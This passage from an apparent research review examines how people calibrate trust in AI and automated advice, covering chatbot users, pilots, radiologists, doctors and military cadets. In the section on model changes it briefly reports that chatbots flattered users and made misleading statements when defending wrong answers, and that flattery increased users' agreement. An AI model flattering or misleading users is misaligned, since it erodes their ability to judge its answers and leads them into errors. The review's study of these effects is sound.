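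Earlier experiments with human advisers found that people can sometimes judge an adviser without feedback by comparing the advice with what they already know. Jones and colleagues largely prevented this by choosing questions so that each participant had been wrong about half of them. On questions with two options, a person who is right 90% of the time will agree with a perfect assistant on 90% of questions and with an always-wrong one on 10%. A person who is guessing will agree with either on about half, so comparing answers won't help them tell the two assistants apart.

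People who are skilled at a task can therefore get some of the feedback that participants in the experiments were not given. A chemist can learn from ordinary use that a chatbot is bad at chemistry by recognising its errors, but a pupil who misses the errors cannot learn this way.

### How unnoticed mistakes can raise trust

A small model with invented numbers shows how experience could even make trust less accurate. Suppose a new user expects a chatbot to be right 80% of the time and holds this belief about as firmly as if they had already seen eight right answers and two wrong ones. Statisticians write this belief as Beta(8,2), which has an average of 8 ÷ (8 + 2) = 0.80. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a belief from evidence, the user adds one to the first number for each answer that seems right and one to the second for each that seems wrong.

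Suppose the chatbot then gives five wrong answers in a row. If the user notices all five, the belief becomes Beta(8,7), and expected reliability falls to 8 ÷ 15, or 0.53. If the user mistakes all five for correct answers, the belief becomes Beta(13,2), and expected reliability rises to 13 ÷ 15, or 0.87.

Longer use does not necessarily correct the mistake. Here the same user sees 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong:

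| Wrong answers the user notices | Belief afterwards | Expected reliability |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 | Beta(88,22) | 0.80 |
| 10 | Beta(98,12) | 0.89 |
| 5 | Beta(103,7) | 0.94 |
| None | Beta(108,2) | 0.98 |

A user who kept noticing only a quarter of the errors would eventually estimate the AI's accuracy at about 0.95, although it is actually 0.80, and would become surer of that estimate over time.

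The model assumes that people count every error they miss as a success. The students in Experiment 2 may not have done so, since their reliance stayed roughly level over five conversations instead of rising. But their reliance started so high that it had little room to rise. Real users probably fall somewhere between ignoring the answers they can't check and counting them all as correct.

To get better at telling right answers from wrong ones, even a user who notices every error would also have to learn which kinds of answer tend to be wrong, for example by keeping separate mental tallies for arithmetic and history.

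### How well people judge their own answers

People could partly make up for missing feedback if they could sense when they were likely to be wrong. In the first study in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people solved 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test and had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each. They averaged 13 correct answers, about three and a half more than people in an earlier study who worked without AI, but they believed they had got 16.5 right.

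Their confidence in individual answers was also a poor guide to which ones were wrong. On a scale from 0 to 100, it averaged 82 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. Someone who rechecked only the answers they felt unsure about would have missed many of the mistakes.

People who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores by more. This is some evidence against the idea that knowing about AI makes people better judges of their work with it, but the correlation was only 0.21, so self-rated understanding accounted for only about 4% of the differences in overestimation. Two other parts of the AI literacy questionnaire, on evaluating AI critically and on using it in practice, had no clear link with overestimation. People who rate their knowledge of AI generously may also rate their test performance generously, in which case the knowledge itself would not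 be the cause. A second study, with 452 people, replicated the findings.

Daniela da Silva Fernandes, one of the researchers, argues that AI tools do not help people learn about their mistakes, according to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*.

AI does not always distort people's view of their own performance. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted how many of six questions they would get right in a final test. On average they underestimated their scores, by 0.93 questions in the group without AI and 0.53 in the group that had AI and no other intervention. The five groups did not differ significantly in the accuracy of these predictions or in the link between confidence and correctness. People in the law-test study judged answers they had produced with ChatGPT, which may be harder because a fluent explanation can make a doubtful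 answer seem correct.

AI can also make people less willing to admit that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked each person six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let them decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong.

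In Study 1b, people declined to answer 44% of the time without AI and 3% of the time when they could ask for AI advice. Across all the groups that had no money at stake, the share of correct answers was 27.5% without AI and 9.2% with it. In Study 2, the only one that measured confidence, average confidence rose from about 30 to 76 out of 100 among people with no money at stake.

Accuracy fell partly because the AI in the study was nearly always wrong, so people who followed it would do badly. The fall does not measure how often AI misleads people in ordinary use. But as Marcoccia and colleagues point out, people with AI gave fewer correct answers in total, so some of them must have dropped answers they knew or could have worked out, rather than only using the AI to fill gaps in their knowledge.

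A small reward for accuracy helped a little. In Study 3, people gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. Those with access to AI asked for its advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and their share of correct answers rose from 11% to 16%. They declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2%, still far less often than people without AI. In Study 4, the advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in many search engines, and the effect was about as large.

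None of these studies tested whether years of using AI make people more willing to say that they don't know. But they suggest how using AI could slow people's learning about when it is wrong. People are most likely to look something up when they feel unsure. If an instant answer removes that uncertainty, they have less reason to check the answer and so fewer chances to discover that it was wrong. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes a similar process, in which fluent answers weaken the sense of difficulty that normally prompts people to monitor their own thinking.

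### What predicts whether people check

In an experiment by Yazan and colleagues, participants answered six factual questions and were free to check. A browser extension logged the pages they visited, so the researchers did not have to rely on what participants said about their habits.

People's existing attitudes, such as their general trust in chatbots, predicted whether they checked an answer better than any feature of the answer did. For example, some of those who checked every answer wrongly assumed the questions were too hard for the chatbot. However, the researchers measured general trust after the task, so people's experience with this chatbot may have influenced their replies.

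The chatbot's tone also mattered. When it was wrong, people agreed more often with a version that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis and emotional language than with a neutral version. Flattery may have a similar effect. In the conversations that Jones and colleagues analysed, people were more likely to change their minds when the AI flattered them in its first message, though the researchers did not vary flattery at random. A friendly tone is no guide to whether an answer is right, but someone who has enjoyed years of friendly conversations with a chatbot may not think to discount the tone.

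Checking did not always help. People who consulted another AI source tended to be more accurate, but people who used ordinary web search did not. The web search result may reflect the choice of questions, since the researchers took the wrong options from misleading search results. Yazan and colleagues also cite five earlier experiments in which searching online made people more likely to believe false or misleading news. A search can therefore falsely reassure people that the chatbot was right, which would count as another success for the chatbot in the illustrative model.

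Regular chatbot users scored higher on chatbot literacy, with a correlation of 0.41, and people with higher chatbot literacy were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. Use might therefore improve judgement indirectly, by teaching people about chatbots. But the influence could run the other way, as it could for the undergraduates who took a test of AI knowledge. The literacy score came from people's own ratings of their familiarity with seven items related to AI and chatbots, so it may partly reflect an interest in technology.

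### Where familiarity should help

The strongest objection to a pessimistic reading is that people do get feedback on some everyday uses of AI. A programmer who runs faulty code may see an error message within seconds. Five short conversations also can't reproduce years of use, in which people meet the same kinds of mistake repeatedly and hear about others from friends and teachers. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback is often subtler than in their study and that longer use could have quite different effects.

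They also explain why good feedback may be uncommon. The results of financial, dietary or career advice can take a long time to appear. A job application can be rejected for many reasons besides a chatbot's poor suggestion. Some historical, political and personal questions never get a clear answer. The table applies this reasoning to several common uses. Its last column is an inference, because nobody has measured how much people learn from each use.

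| Use | How the user might discover a mistake | Likely benefit of experience |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | An error message within seconds, but perhaps nothing if the code runs and gives a wrong result | Large for crashes, small for hidden faults |
| Finding a setting on a phone | The menu is not where the chatbot said | Large |
| Practice problems | An answer key, if the student looks at it | Large for students who look |
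| An essay for school | A teacher's comment days later, if the teacher spots the error | Moderate at best |
| Advice on diet, money or careers | A result months later, with many other possible causes | Small |
| Questions about history or politics | Usually nothing, unless the user looks it up | Little or none |

A teenager who has written programs with AI for three years should therefore have a good sense of when its code will crash, but may be no better than a beginner at judging its account of the French Revolution. The US teenagers Pew surveyed most commonly used AI to search for information and get help with schoolwork, where feedback is often slow or missing. Schools could provide that feedback on homework by marking AI-assisted work in enough detail to show where the AI went wrong. Training that deliberately shows people a system's errors works on the same principle.

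Better AI also gives users fewer mistakes to learn from. Suppose a student asks a chatbot 1,000 questions and checks one answer in ten. If the chatbot is wrong 20% of the time, the student will find about 20 mistakes, which may be enough to reveal a pattern. If it is wrong 2% of the time, the student will find about two. The student is much better off overall but learns almost nothing about where the chatbot still makes mistakes.

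What people learn from using one model can also become outdated when another replaces it. Jones and colleagues had to change models for Experiment 4 because OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5. On the same questions, GPT-4.5 had flattered people in 40% of conversations, compared with 8% for GPT-5. But when defending a wrong answer, GPT-5 made misleading statements in 84% of conversations, compared with 66% for GPT-4.5. A user who had learned to treat GPT-4.5's flattery as a warning sign would have seen that sign much less often with GPT-5.

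## Automation bias in pilots and radiologists

People can learn from a machine's mistakes only if they notice them, and skill at the task should help them notice. Pilots and radiologists train for years to do work that machines now help with, so experiments on them can show how much skill protects people from a machine's errors. Experienced participants usually did better than beginners when a machine was wrong, but many still followed it. Skill seems to help less when the machine fails to raise an alarm.

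### A false fire alarm in the cockpit

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, tested professional pilots of aircraft with "glass cockpits", in which screens replace most of the dials. They flew simulated flights in which the automated systems sometimes failed. In one event, the alerting system reported an engine fire, although no other instrument showed signs of one. *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I*, a review for NASA by Mosier, Fischer and colleagues (2017), reports that every pilot shut down the engine, which was working normally.

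There is a case for shutting down the engine, because an airliner can usually fly with one engine off but might not survive a real fire. However, the pilots don't seem to have weighed those risks knowing that nothing else supported the alarm. Afterwards, they tended to remember other signs of fire that had never appeared, which the researchers called "phantom memory". In a 2001 study, two crews left the engine running, and both knew that no other instrument had confirmed the fire.

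Phantom memory could also prevent pilots from learning from false alarms. A pilot who falsely remembers several signs of fire will count a false alarm as a correct warning, much as a chatbot user may count an unnoticed mistake as a right answer.

Among pilots with similar training in the 1998 study, those who felt more accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments, and they made fewer errors.

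Students make the same kinds of mistake. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA from the same line of research, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map never were, so the students should have ignored the aid whenever it contradicted the instruments.

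The aid gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.92 of them on average. Only one student followed none. The aid also failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

The students estimated that 82% of the aid's instructions were right, when the true figure was 94%, so overestimating its accuracy was not why they followed it.

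All of the pilots followed the false fire alarm, so professional skill did not make them immune to automation bias. The students followed about two-thirds of their wrong instructions, but the difference does not show that flying experience made the pilots worse, because pressing a button in a laboratory has much lower stakes than an engine fire. Working with a partner did not help students in another of Skitka's laboratory experiments, where 48 pairs made about as many errors as 48 students working alone.

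### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists, from beginners to veterans, the same 50 mammograms to see what difference skill makes. The radiologists sorted the mammograms into the categories of BI-RADS, a standard system for describing findings in breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next. The least experienced group averaged 2.8 years of work, the middle group 5.4 and the most experienced 15.2, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023).

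Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the researchers had chosen but the radiologists believed an AI had produced. The first ten suggestions were all right, which helped the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
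| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

The groups performed almost identically when the suggestions were right, but when the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the least experienced. A hospital with a very accurate AI might therefore struggle to tell from everyday results which radiologists could catch its mistakes.

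The protection also seems to take a long time to develop. The middle group had nearly twice as many years of experience as the beginners but scored only five points higher when the suggestions were wrong.

These figures also allow a rough estimate of discrimination. Radiologists who rated a mammogram correctly when the suggestion was right had in effect accepted it. Those who rated one incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong may have accepted it or chosen a different wrong category. The least experienced group therefore accepted 79.7% of right suggestions and at most 80.2% of wrong ones, so its discrimination could have been as low as −0.5 points. The minimum was 6 points for the middle group and 28 for the most experienced, so only the most experienced radiologists clearly responded very differently to right and wrong suggestions.

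Thomas Dratsch, who led the study, had expected beginners to be affected but was surprised that veterans were too, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. The least experienced radiologists were also less confident in their own ratings. That fits the chatbot experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which people who felt unsure were easier to persuade.

The experiment does not show how often radiologists make such errors in practice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and medical diagnosis, points out that the error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use and that no patient's care depended on the readings. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Some of what looks like automation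 bias may therefore be a general readiness to take advice when unsure.

The differences in the table combine the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, because they compare readings made with each. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder than the rest, that would widen the differences further. To measure the harm alone, researchers need to know how the same people would have judged the same images without AI.

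### Doctors tested with and without AI

Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, had that information. They showed 259 Swedish medical students and primary care doctors 21 photographs of eardrums. For each one, participants chose between a normal ear, an acute infection and fluid behind the eardrum. They then saw the same photographs again in a new order, with diagnoses from a fictitious AI that was right about 18 and wrong about three. These are the results for those three:

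| Participants | Correct without AI | Correct with the AI's wrong diagnosis | Fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% | 18 |
| Doctors, up to 5 years' experience | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Doctors, 6–10 years | 42% | 27% | 15 |
| Doctors, 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | 20 |

The most experienced doctors were the most accurate when given wrong advice, mainly because they had been the most accurate without advice. They lost as many percentage points as the students did, but this was a smaller share of their correct answers, about a third compared with half for the students. Hedman and colleagues conclude that less experienced participants were misled more often.

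The three photographs on which the AI was wrong were also unusually hard. Without AI, participants diagnosed 41% of them correctly, compared with 67% of the others. With AI, they diagnosed 25% of the three correctly and 83% of the others. That 58-point difference is similar to the largest differences among the radiologists, but the wrong advice lowered accuracy on the three photographs by only 16 points. The mammography results may similarly overstate the harm from wrong suggestions.

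Hedman and colleagues also counted how often people changed their minds. When the AI was wrong, participants who had been right on their own gave up their answer 54% of the time (174 of 322 cases). When the AI was right, participants who had been wrong on their own switched to the right answer 51% of the time (784 of 1,530 cases). So when they disagreed with the AI, they were about as likely to give up a right answer as to correct a wrong one. Some of these changes had nothing to do with the AI, since people also dropped 9% of their right answers when it agreed with them.

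Experience made only a modest difference here. After wrong advice, the most experienced doctors gave up about 47% of their right answers, and the least experienced gave up about 55%. These percentages come from Hedman and colleagues' ratios of right answers given up to right answers kept, which were 0.9 and 1.2. The estimates are rough because there were only three wrong diagnoses and only 34 doctors in the most experienced group.

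*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), a German study, found much stronger protection. Nine radiologists read 20 scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with and once without a commercial AI that detects aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries. The AI raised false alarms on half of the scans. Beforehand, the radiologists saw five examples in which the AI had been right.

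The three least experienced radiologists confidently rated the falsely flagged spots as clear in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The three most experienced did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. The middle group's count fell from 18 to 14 with the AI, which could be due to chance. The least experienced radiologists also recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times with the AI and 9 times without it. The most experienced worked about a quarter faster with the AI and were no less accurate.

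The beginners also gained the most from the AI. They found 69% of the aneurysms without it and all of them with it, while the most experienced radiologists went from 94% to 97%. A beginner might therefore reasonably follow such an AI more than an expert does, as long as someone else deals with the false alarms.

The two studies may disagree because years of work do not always bring skill at a particular task. The veterans in Kim's study were certified specialists in brain imaging. The primary care doctors in the other study see all kinds of illness. Those with at least 11 years' experience diagnosed 69% of the eardrums correctly without AI, only five percentage points more than the students. Kim and colleagues also tested only three veterans, so chance could easily explain part of the difference.

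Skilled people also sometimes go along with a machine they believe is wrong. Two radiologists in Kim's study said they would feel obliged to follow up an AI's finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) reports something similar among radiologists in training, who received wrong risk estimates from a language model. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly, they still changed the recommended treatment or follow-up to match the AI.

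Doctors have also followed incorrect machine outputs outside the laboratory. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) that a computer had misread as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the misreading in about a quarter of cases, and a tenth of cases led to unnecessary drug treatment.

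### When the machine stays silent

In all of these medical studies, the machine made a specific claim that an expert could check. Experts have less protection against omission errors because nothing prompts them to look again. Sánchez describes a study in which ten professional breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

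Similar results come from aviation. Mosier and colleagues cite experiments in which, with automated help, pilots were less likely to notice engine faults and air traffic controllers were less likely to notice aircraft on conflicting paths. These findings agree with the 2010 review in *Human Factors* on complacency among experts.

Several radiologists in Kim's study showed how this might happen. They assumed the makers of a commercial product would have designed it to miss very little, so they worried little about what it might overlook. That may well be true of a particular product, but anyone who believes it has less reason to search the rest of the scan.

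AI can improve overall results despite such errors. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, breast screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, according to Sánchez. Radiologists can miss more of the cancers that an AI misses and still find more in total if the AI finds enough others that they would have overlooked.

### Years of practice and years with the tool

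"Experience" can mean years of doing the work or years of using the machine, and these may have opposite effects. Reading thousands of mammograms helps someone form their own opinion to compare with the machine's, but years of using a machine that is nearly always right may lead them to stop forming one. Mosier and colleagues write that experience with highly reliable automation can make complacency worse, and that professional pilots are known to over-rely on automation more often than they neglect it.

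Some researchers have argued that checking a reliable machine less often is good calibration. Mosier and colleagues answer that modern aircraft systems are so reliable that pilots who followed this rule would hardly check them. Both points have merit, but rare failures can still justify frequent checks in an aircraft, because a missed failure can kill everyone on board.

Most experiments on doctors provide little evidence about the effects of long use. Dratsch's radiologists believed they were using a newly developed product, and Hedman's participants had never used the fictitious AI before. The veterans therefore had years of professional practice but no time to grow used to the AI, which should be close to the best case for expertise as a protection against automation bias. The pilots in the 1998 study were skilled at flying and used to automated cockpits, and all of them followed the false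 alarm. The tasks are too different for a firm conclusion, but radiologists' protection might weaken after ten years with a good AI.

No experiment described here varied professional experience and experience with AI separately. Researchers could do so by comparing equally skilled radiologists who had used the same AI for different lengths of time. They would also need a separate measure of how well the radiologists understood how the AI works.

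Young people who grow up with AI assistants may start a profession with a decade of AI use but no practice at the work itself, almost the reverse of Dratsch's veterans. The evidence from radiology suggests that practice at the work is what helps people notice a wrong answer.

Even experts can use their own judgement only if checking the AI's output is manageable. Sánchez suggests that a doctor can easily look again at a spot an AI has marked on an image, whereas checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, an AI model, had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, although the model alone scored 92%.

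The doctors therefore gained little from an adviser that outperformed them. The trial's researchers proposed, as one explanation, that doctors dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but did not test this. If this is right, confidence in one's own skill can also do harm by leading to under-reliance. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024), a joint statement by five radiology societies, warns about algorithm aversion as well as automation bias.

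### Losing a skill, or never learning it

If skill protects people from a machine's errors, it matters whether using the machine weakens that skill, a loss researchers call deskilling. Sánchez searched four databases for studies of AI in diagnosis published since 2015 and found only one with direct evidence of deskilling.

That study followed 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel) at four Polish centres. The researchers compared procedures done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of procedures before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). Given the number of procedures, the true fall could plausibly be between about 2 and 10 percentage points.

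The doctors may have come to depend on the AI to direct their attention. But the procedures weren't randomly assigned to the two periods, so differences in the patients or the season could also have affected the result. Three months is too short to show whether the effect lasts. Sánchez seems right to treat the result as an early warning.

Pilots have had longer to lose skills to automation. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014) explains that flight computers now calculate the route, track the aircraft's position and help the crew recognise system failures. Pilots once did this thinking themselves, and they still need those skills to notice when a computer is wrong. In a study of 16 pilots, these skills faded without practice. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (2014) reports that pilots who rely too much on automation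 can lose the critical thinking that helps them adapt to unexpected situations.

The doctors and pilots in these studies had learned their skills before they came to rely on automation. A trainee who relies on AI from the first day may never develop those skills, and this would be harder to detect because there would be no earlier performance to compare. Everyday results might not reveal the missing skills either, since a trainee with a good AI could look fully competent until the AI made a mistake.

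Whether AI slows learning probably depends on how trainees use it. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) asked radiologists in training why they had revised their readings after seeing an AI's output. Some changed a rating because the AI pointed out something they had overlooked, which could teach them where to look next time. Others changed only how confident they felt, mostly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. Relying on the AI in this way gives them little practice at reading the image.

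The beginners in Kim's study may have benefited in the first way, since the AI showed them aneurysms they had missed on their own. But the study did not test whether they could later find more aneurysms without it. Skitka's experiments also tested training people to resist a machine's errors, with mixed results, but such training is different from learning to read a scan.

Sánchez proposes that hospitals study whether regularly testing doctors without AI would improve safety. Such tests would show whether trainees' skills were still growing, if the tests started early and included cases that the AI tends to get wrong.

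## AI knowledge and military education in one aircraft-recognition experiment

The experiments on pilots and doctors compared people with different skill levels but did not measure their knowledge of AI. Two experiments on military decisions measured this, using a task that takes only minutes to learn. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave the task to about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave it to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with members of the public of about the same age. They call the cadets "AI natives" but attribute their better results mainly to their education.

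### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. The two sides' aircraft differed in the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. Participants practised on five pictures without a time limit and learned after each one whether they had been right. They then had ten or seven seconds to judge each of ten pictures that showed the aircraft less clearly. They could still find the answer in the five easier pictures by comparing them with a guide, but in the five harder ones, one of the three features could be completely out of sight.

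After most answers, participants received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained for this task or still being tested and trained. Participants then kept their first answer or changed it. In about one trial in nine, they received no advice and could not change their answer.

The researchers decided at random whether each recommendation was right, so every adviser, including the supposedly well-tested ones, was right about half the time. Participants did not know this. Deferring to such an adviser would make anyone who could recognise the aircraft less accurate, but would not hurt anyone who was guessing.

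About half of the recommendations agreed with a person's first answer, regardless of their skill, so someone who followed every recommendation would change about 50% of their answers. Participants in the nine-country experiment changed 23%. If they rarely changed an answer that the adviser had agreed with, they switched nearly half the time when it disagreed with them.

### How AI background affected switching

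Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall as people learned more about it. They based this on the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people who know little about a subject to overestimate their knowledge. They predicted that people with no background in AI would be wary of it, those with a little would trust it too much, and those with a lot would know when to question it.

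The researchers measured AI background with an index that combined familiarity, knowledge and experience. Familiarity covered how people had come across AI, from hearing about it in the news to doing AI research. Knowledge was the score on two quiz questions, such as which types of AI exist. Experience covered programming and using applications such as translation tools and chatbots, including whether people realised that these used AI. Knowledge counted for only a fifth of the index because the quiz was so hard that only 25 people in the sample got full marks.

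The results had the expected shape. These are the predicted shares of participants who changed their answer after advice from the AI, with other characteristics held at their averages:

| Measure | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Overall AI background | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The fall at the top is less certain than the table suggests. Horowitz and Kahn fitted a curve to the overall index in which the log-odds of switching (the natural logarithm of the odds) change by 1.289*b* − 1.547*b*², where *b* is a person's background score between 0 and 1. Starting from 20% at a score of 0, the curve peaks at about 25% at a score of 0.42 and falls to 16% at a perfect score of 1. The highest score in the paper's summary table is 0.86, for which the formula gives about 19%, so the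 16% figure appears to describe someone with more AI background than anyone in the experiment.

The position of the peak is also uncertain. In the simple averages, switching peaked at a score of around 0.2 and fell beyond about 0.3. The fitted curve, which adjusts for country, education and other characteristics, peaks at 0.42. At least three-quarters of participants scored lower than that, so by this estimate most were still in the range where more AI background went with more switching.

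Either way, the effect was small. The statistical models predicted individual decisions only slightly better than a model that included none of the participants' characteristics. The analysis also left out about a third of the decisions made with AI advice, apparently because some participants had not answered questions about their politics or their attitudes to AI.

Of the three measures, familiarity is the closest to exposure, so its result is the most relevant to people who grow up with AI. Switching rose more steeply with familiarity than with knowledge or experience, and even the most familiar participants switched slightly more than the least familiar ones. The top of the familiarity scale required formal education, work experience or research in AI, so daily chatbot use alone would not have been enough to reach it. A teenager with years of casual use and no lessons in AI might well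 score in the middle, where people switched most.

This is a guess, because the experiment compared different people at one time rather than following the same people as they learned about AI. Someone whose score rises from low to middling may not defer more to AI. People who find AI persuasive may also be more inclined to read about it.

The Dunning–Kruger explanation is also largely untested, because Horowitz and Kahn measured what people knew about AI but not how much they thought they knew. Overconfidence may even reduce reliance on AI when people overrate themselves rather than the AI. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI recommendations that they should have accepted.

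### Why switching is an incomplete measure

Horowitz and Kahn mostly counted how often people changed their answers, regardless of whether the advice was right. The fall from 25% to 16% could therefore mean that people with the most AI background followed fewer wrong recommendations, fewer right ones, or fewer of both.

One result in the paper's appendix bears on accuracy. Among participants who got fewer than three of the five practice pictures right, the share of answer changes made because of the AI that corrected a mistake, rather than introducing one, rose with AI background from about 50% to nearly 70%. If their first answers were guesses, switching indiscriminately would correct a mistake about half the time, so those with the most AI background seem to have chosen more carefully when to switch.

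This is the experiment's best evidence that AI background goes with better calibrated trust, but it doesn't establish that AI knowledge was the reason. Knowing about machine learning doesn't teach people to recognize aircraft, and those with more AI background may have been better educated or more attentive. The share also depends on how often people's first answers were wrong, since people who make more mistakes have more to correct.

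People who got every practice picture wrong later changed their answers more than 25% of the time after advice from the AI, compared with 18% for those who got every picture right. The more skilled participants switched about 20% of the time when the AI was described as well tested and 16% when it was described as still in testing, but the description made little difference to people with low practice scores.

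### The effect of age

Participants in the nine-country experiment were 18 to 93 years old, with an average age of 46.5. In the models that included AI background, the estimated effect of age was almost exactly zero. Allowing for the margin of error, a 30-year difference in age would change the switching rate by at most about two percentage points. In the models without AI background, the estimated effect was only a little larger, at less than 1.5 points for a 30-year difference.

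Like the analysis by Cohn and colleagues, these models assume that age has a linear effect, but a more direct comparison gave a consistent result. Kahn and colleagues later looked separately at the 702 participants who were 25 or younger and had attended university. These young participants changed their answers after 23% of recommendations, the same share as the full sample, and got 52% of the practice pictures right, compared with 53% for the full sample.

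Cohn and colleagues found moderate differences between generations in how people rated a chatbot's answers, but these ratings may not translate into decisions. Age groups that switched answers equally often could still differ in accuracy. The aircraft-recognition survey took place in 2022, when even the youngest participants had little or no experience with modern chatbots. It is therefore better evidence that youth alone makes little difference than that growing up with AI assistants makes little difference.

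### Cadets and members of the public

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues invited 529 cadets to do the same task for a tiny amount of course credit, and 236 (44.6%) completed the survey. All were taking a compulsory course in international relations, so they came from many fields of study. The researchers compared them with the 702 young members of the public from the 2022 experiment.

Kahn and colleagues thought the cadets might do either worse or better. Officers may feel pressure to decide quickly and may believe that machines are more accurate than they are. On the other hand, West Point teaches cadets about military technology, and they know that they may one day use it in combat. The cadets turned out to follow wrong advice less often:

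| | West Point cadets | Public aged 25 or under |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 | 702 |
| Year of the survey | 2025 | 2022 |
| Practice pictures identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Followed the AI's wrong advice | 20 of 516 trials (3.9%) | 143 of 1,592 trials (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting the AI's right advice | 229 of 516 trials (44.4%) | 718 of 1,592 trials (45.1%) |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of trials with wrong advice only (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

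The adjusted rates come from a statistical model of 870 trials that accounts for practice scores, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex. The true rate plausibly lies between 4.4% and 12.1% for the cadets and between 15.0% and 21.3% for the public. All the figures for right and wrong advice come from the easier pictures, where participants could see enough to check the AI.

The adjusted rates are about twice the simple percentages, mainly because the denominators differ. The totals of 516 and 1,592 seem to include every easier trial with AI advice, right or wrong. Each person had five easier trials, and about four in nine trials came with AI advice, which gives 524 trials for 236 cadets and 1,560 for 702 members of the public, close to those totals. If about half of that advice was wrong, the cadets followed 20 of roughly 258 wrong recommendations, or 8%, and the public followed 143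 of roughly 796, or 18%.

The figures for right advice are doubtful for the same reason. If the AI was right in about 258 of the cadets' trials, their 229 rejections would mean they rejected 89% of its right advice, and the public would have rejected 90%. Those rates are implausible for people who gave way to the AI in a large share of their disagreements with it. The counts probably include trials in which the AI's right answer matched the person's first answer, so there was nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer.

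The similar percentages therefore don't show that the two groups were equally prone to algorithm aversion. The cadets' practice scores suggest that their first answers were right more often, so more of the responses counted as rejections would have been harmless. The cadets may have rejected useful advice less often than the public did, but the published counts aren't enough to establish this or to measure reliably how well either group told good advice from bad.

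A similar problem affects the results for wrong advice, though it probably makes the cadets look worse than they were. Wrong advice can mislead people into switching only if their first answer was right. If the cadets started with more right answers, they had more chances to make this error and still made it less often. Their rate is based on only 20 errors, so its exact size is uncertain.

The experiment also tested only commission errors. Participants always gave their own answer before hearing from the adviser, so they could not miss an aircraft because the AI failed to flag it.

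### Different beliefs about AI

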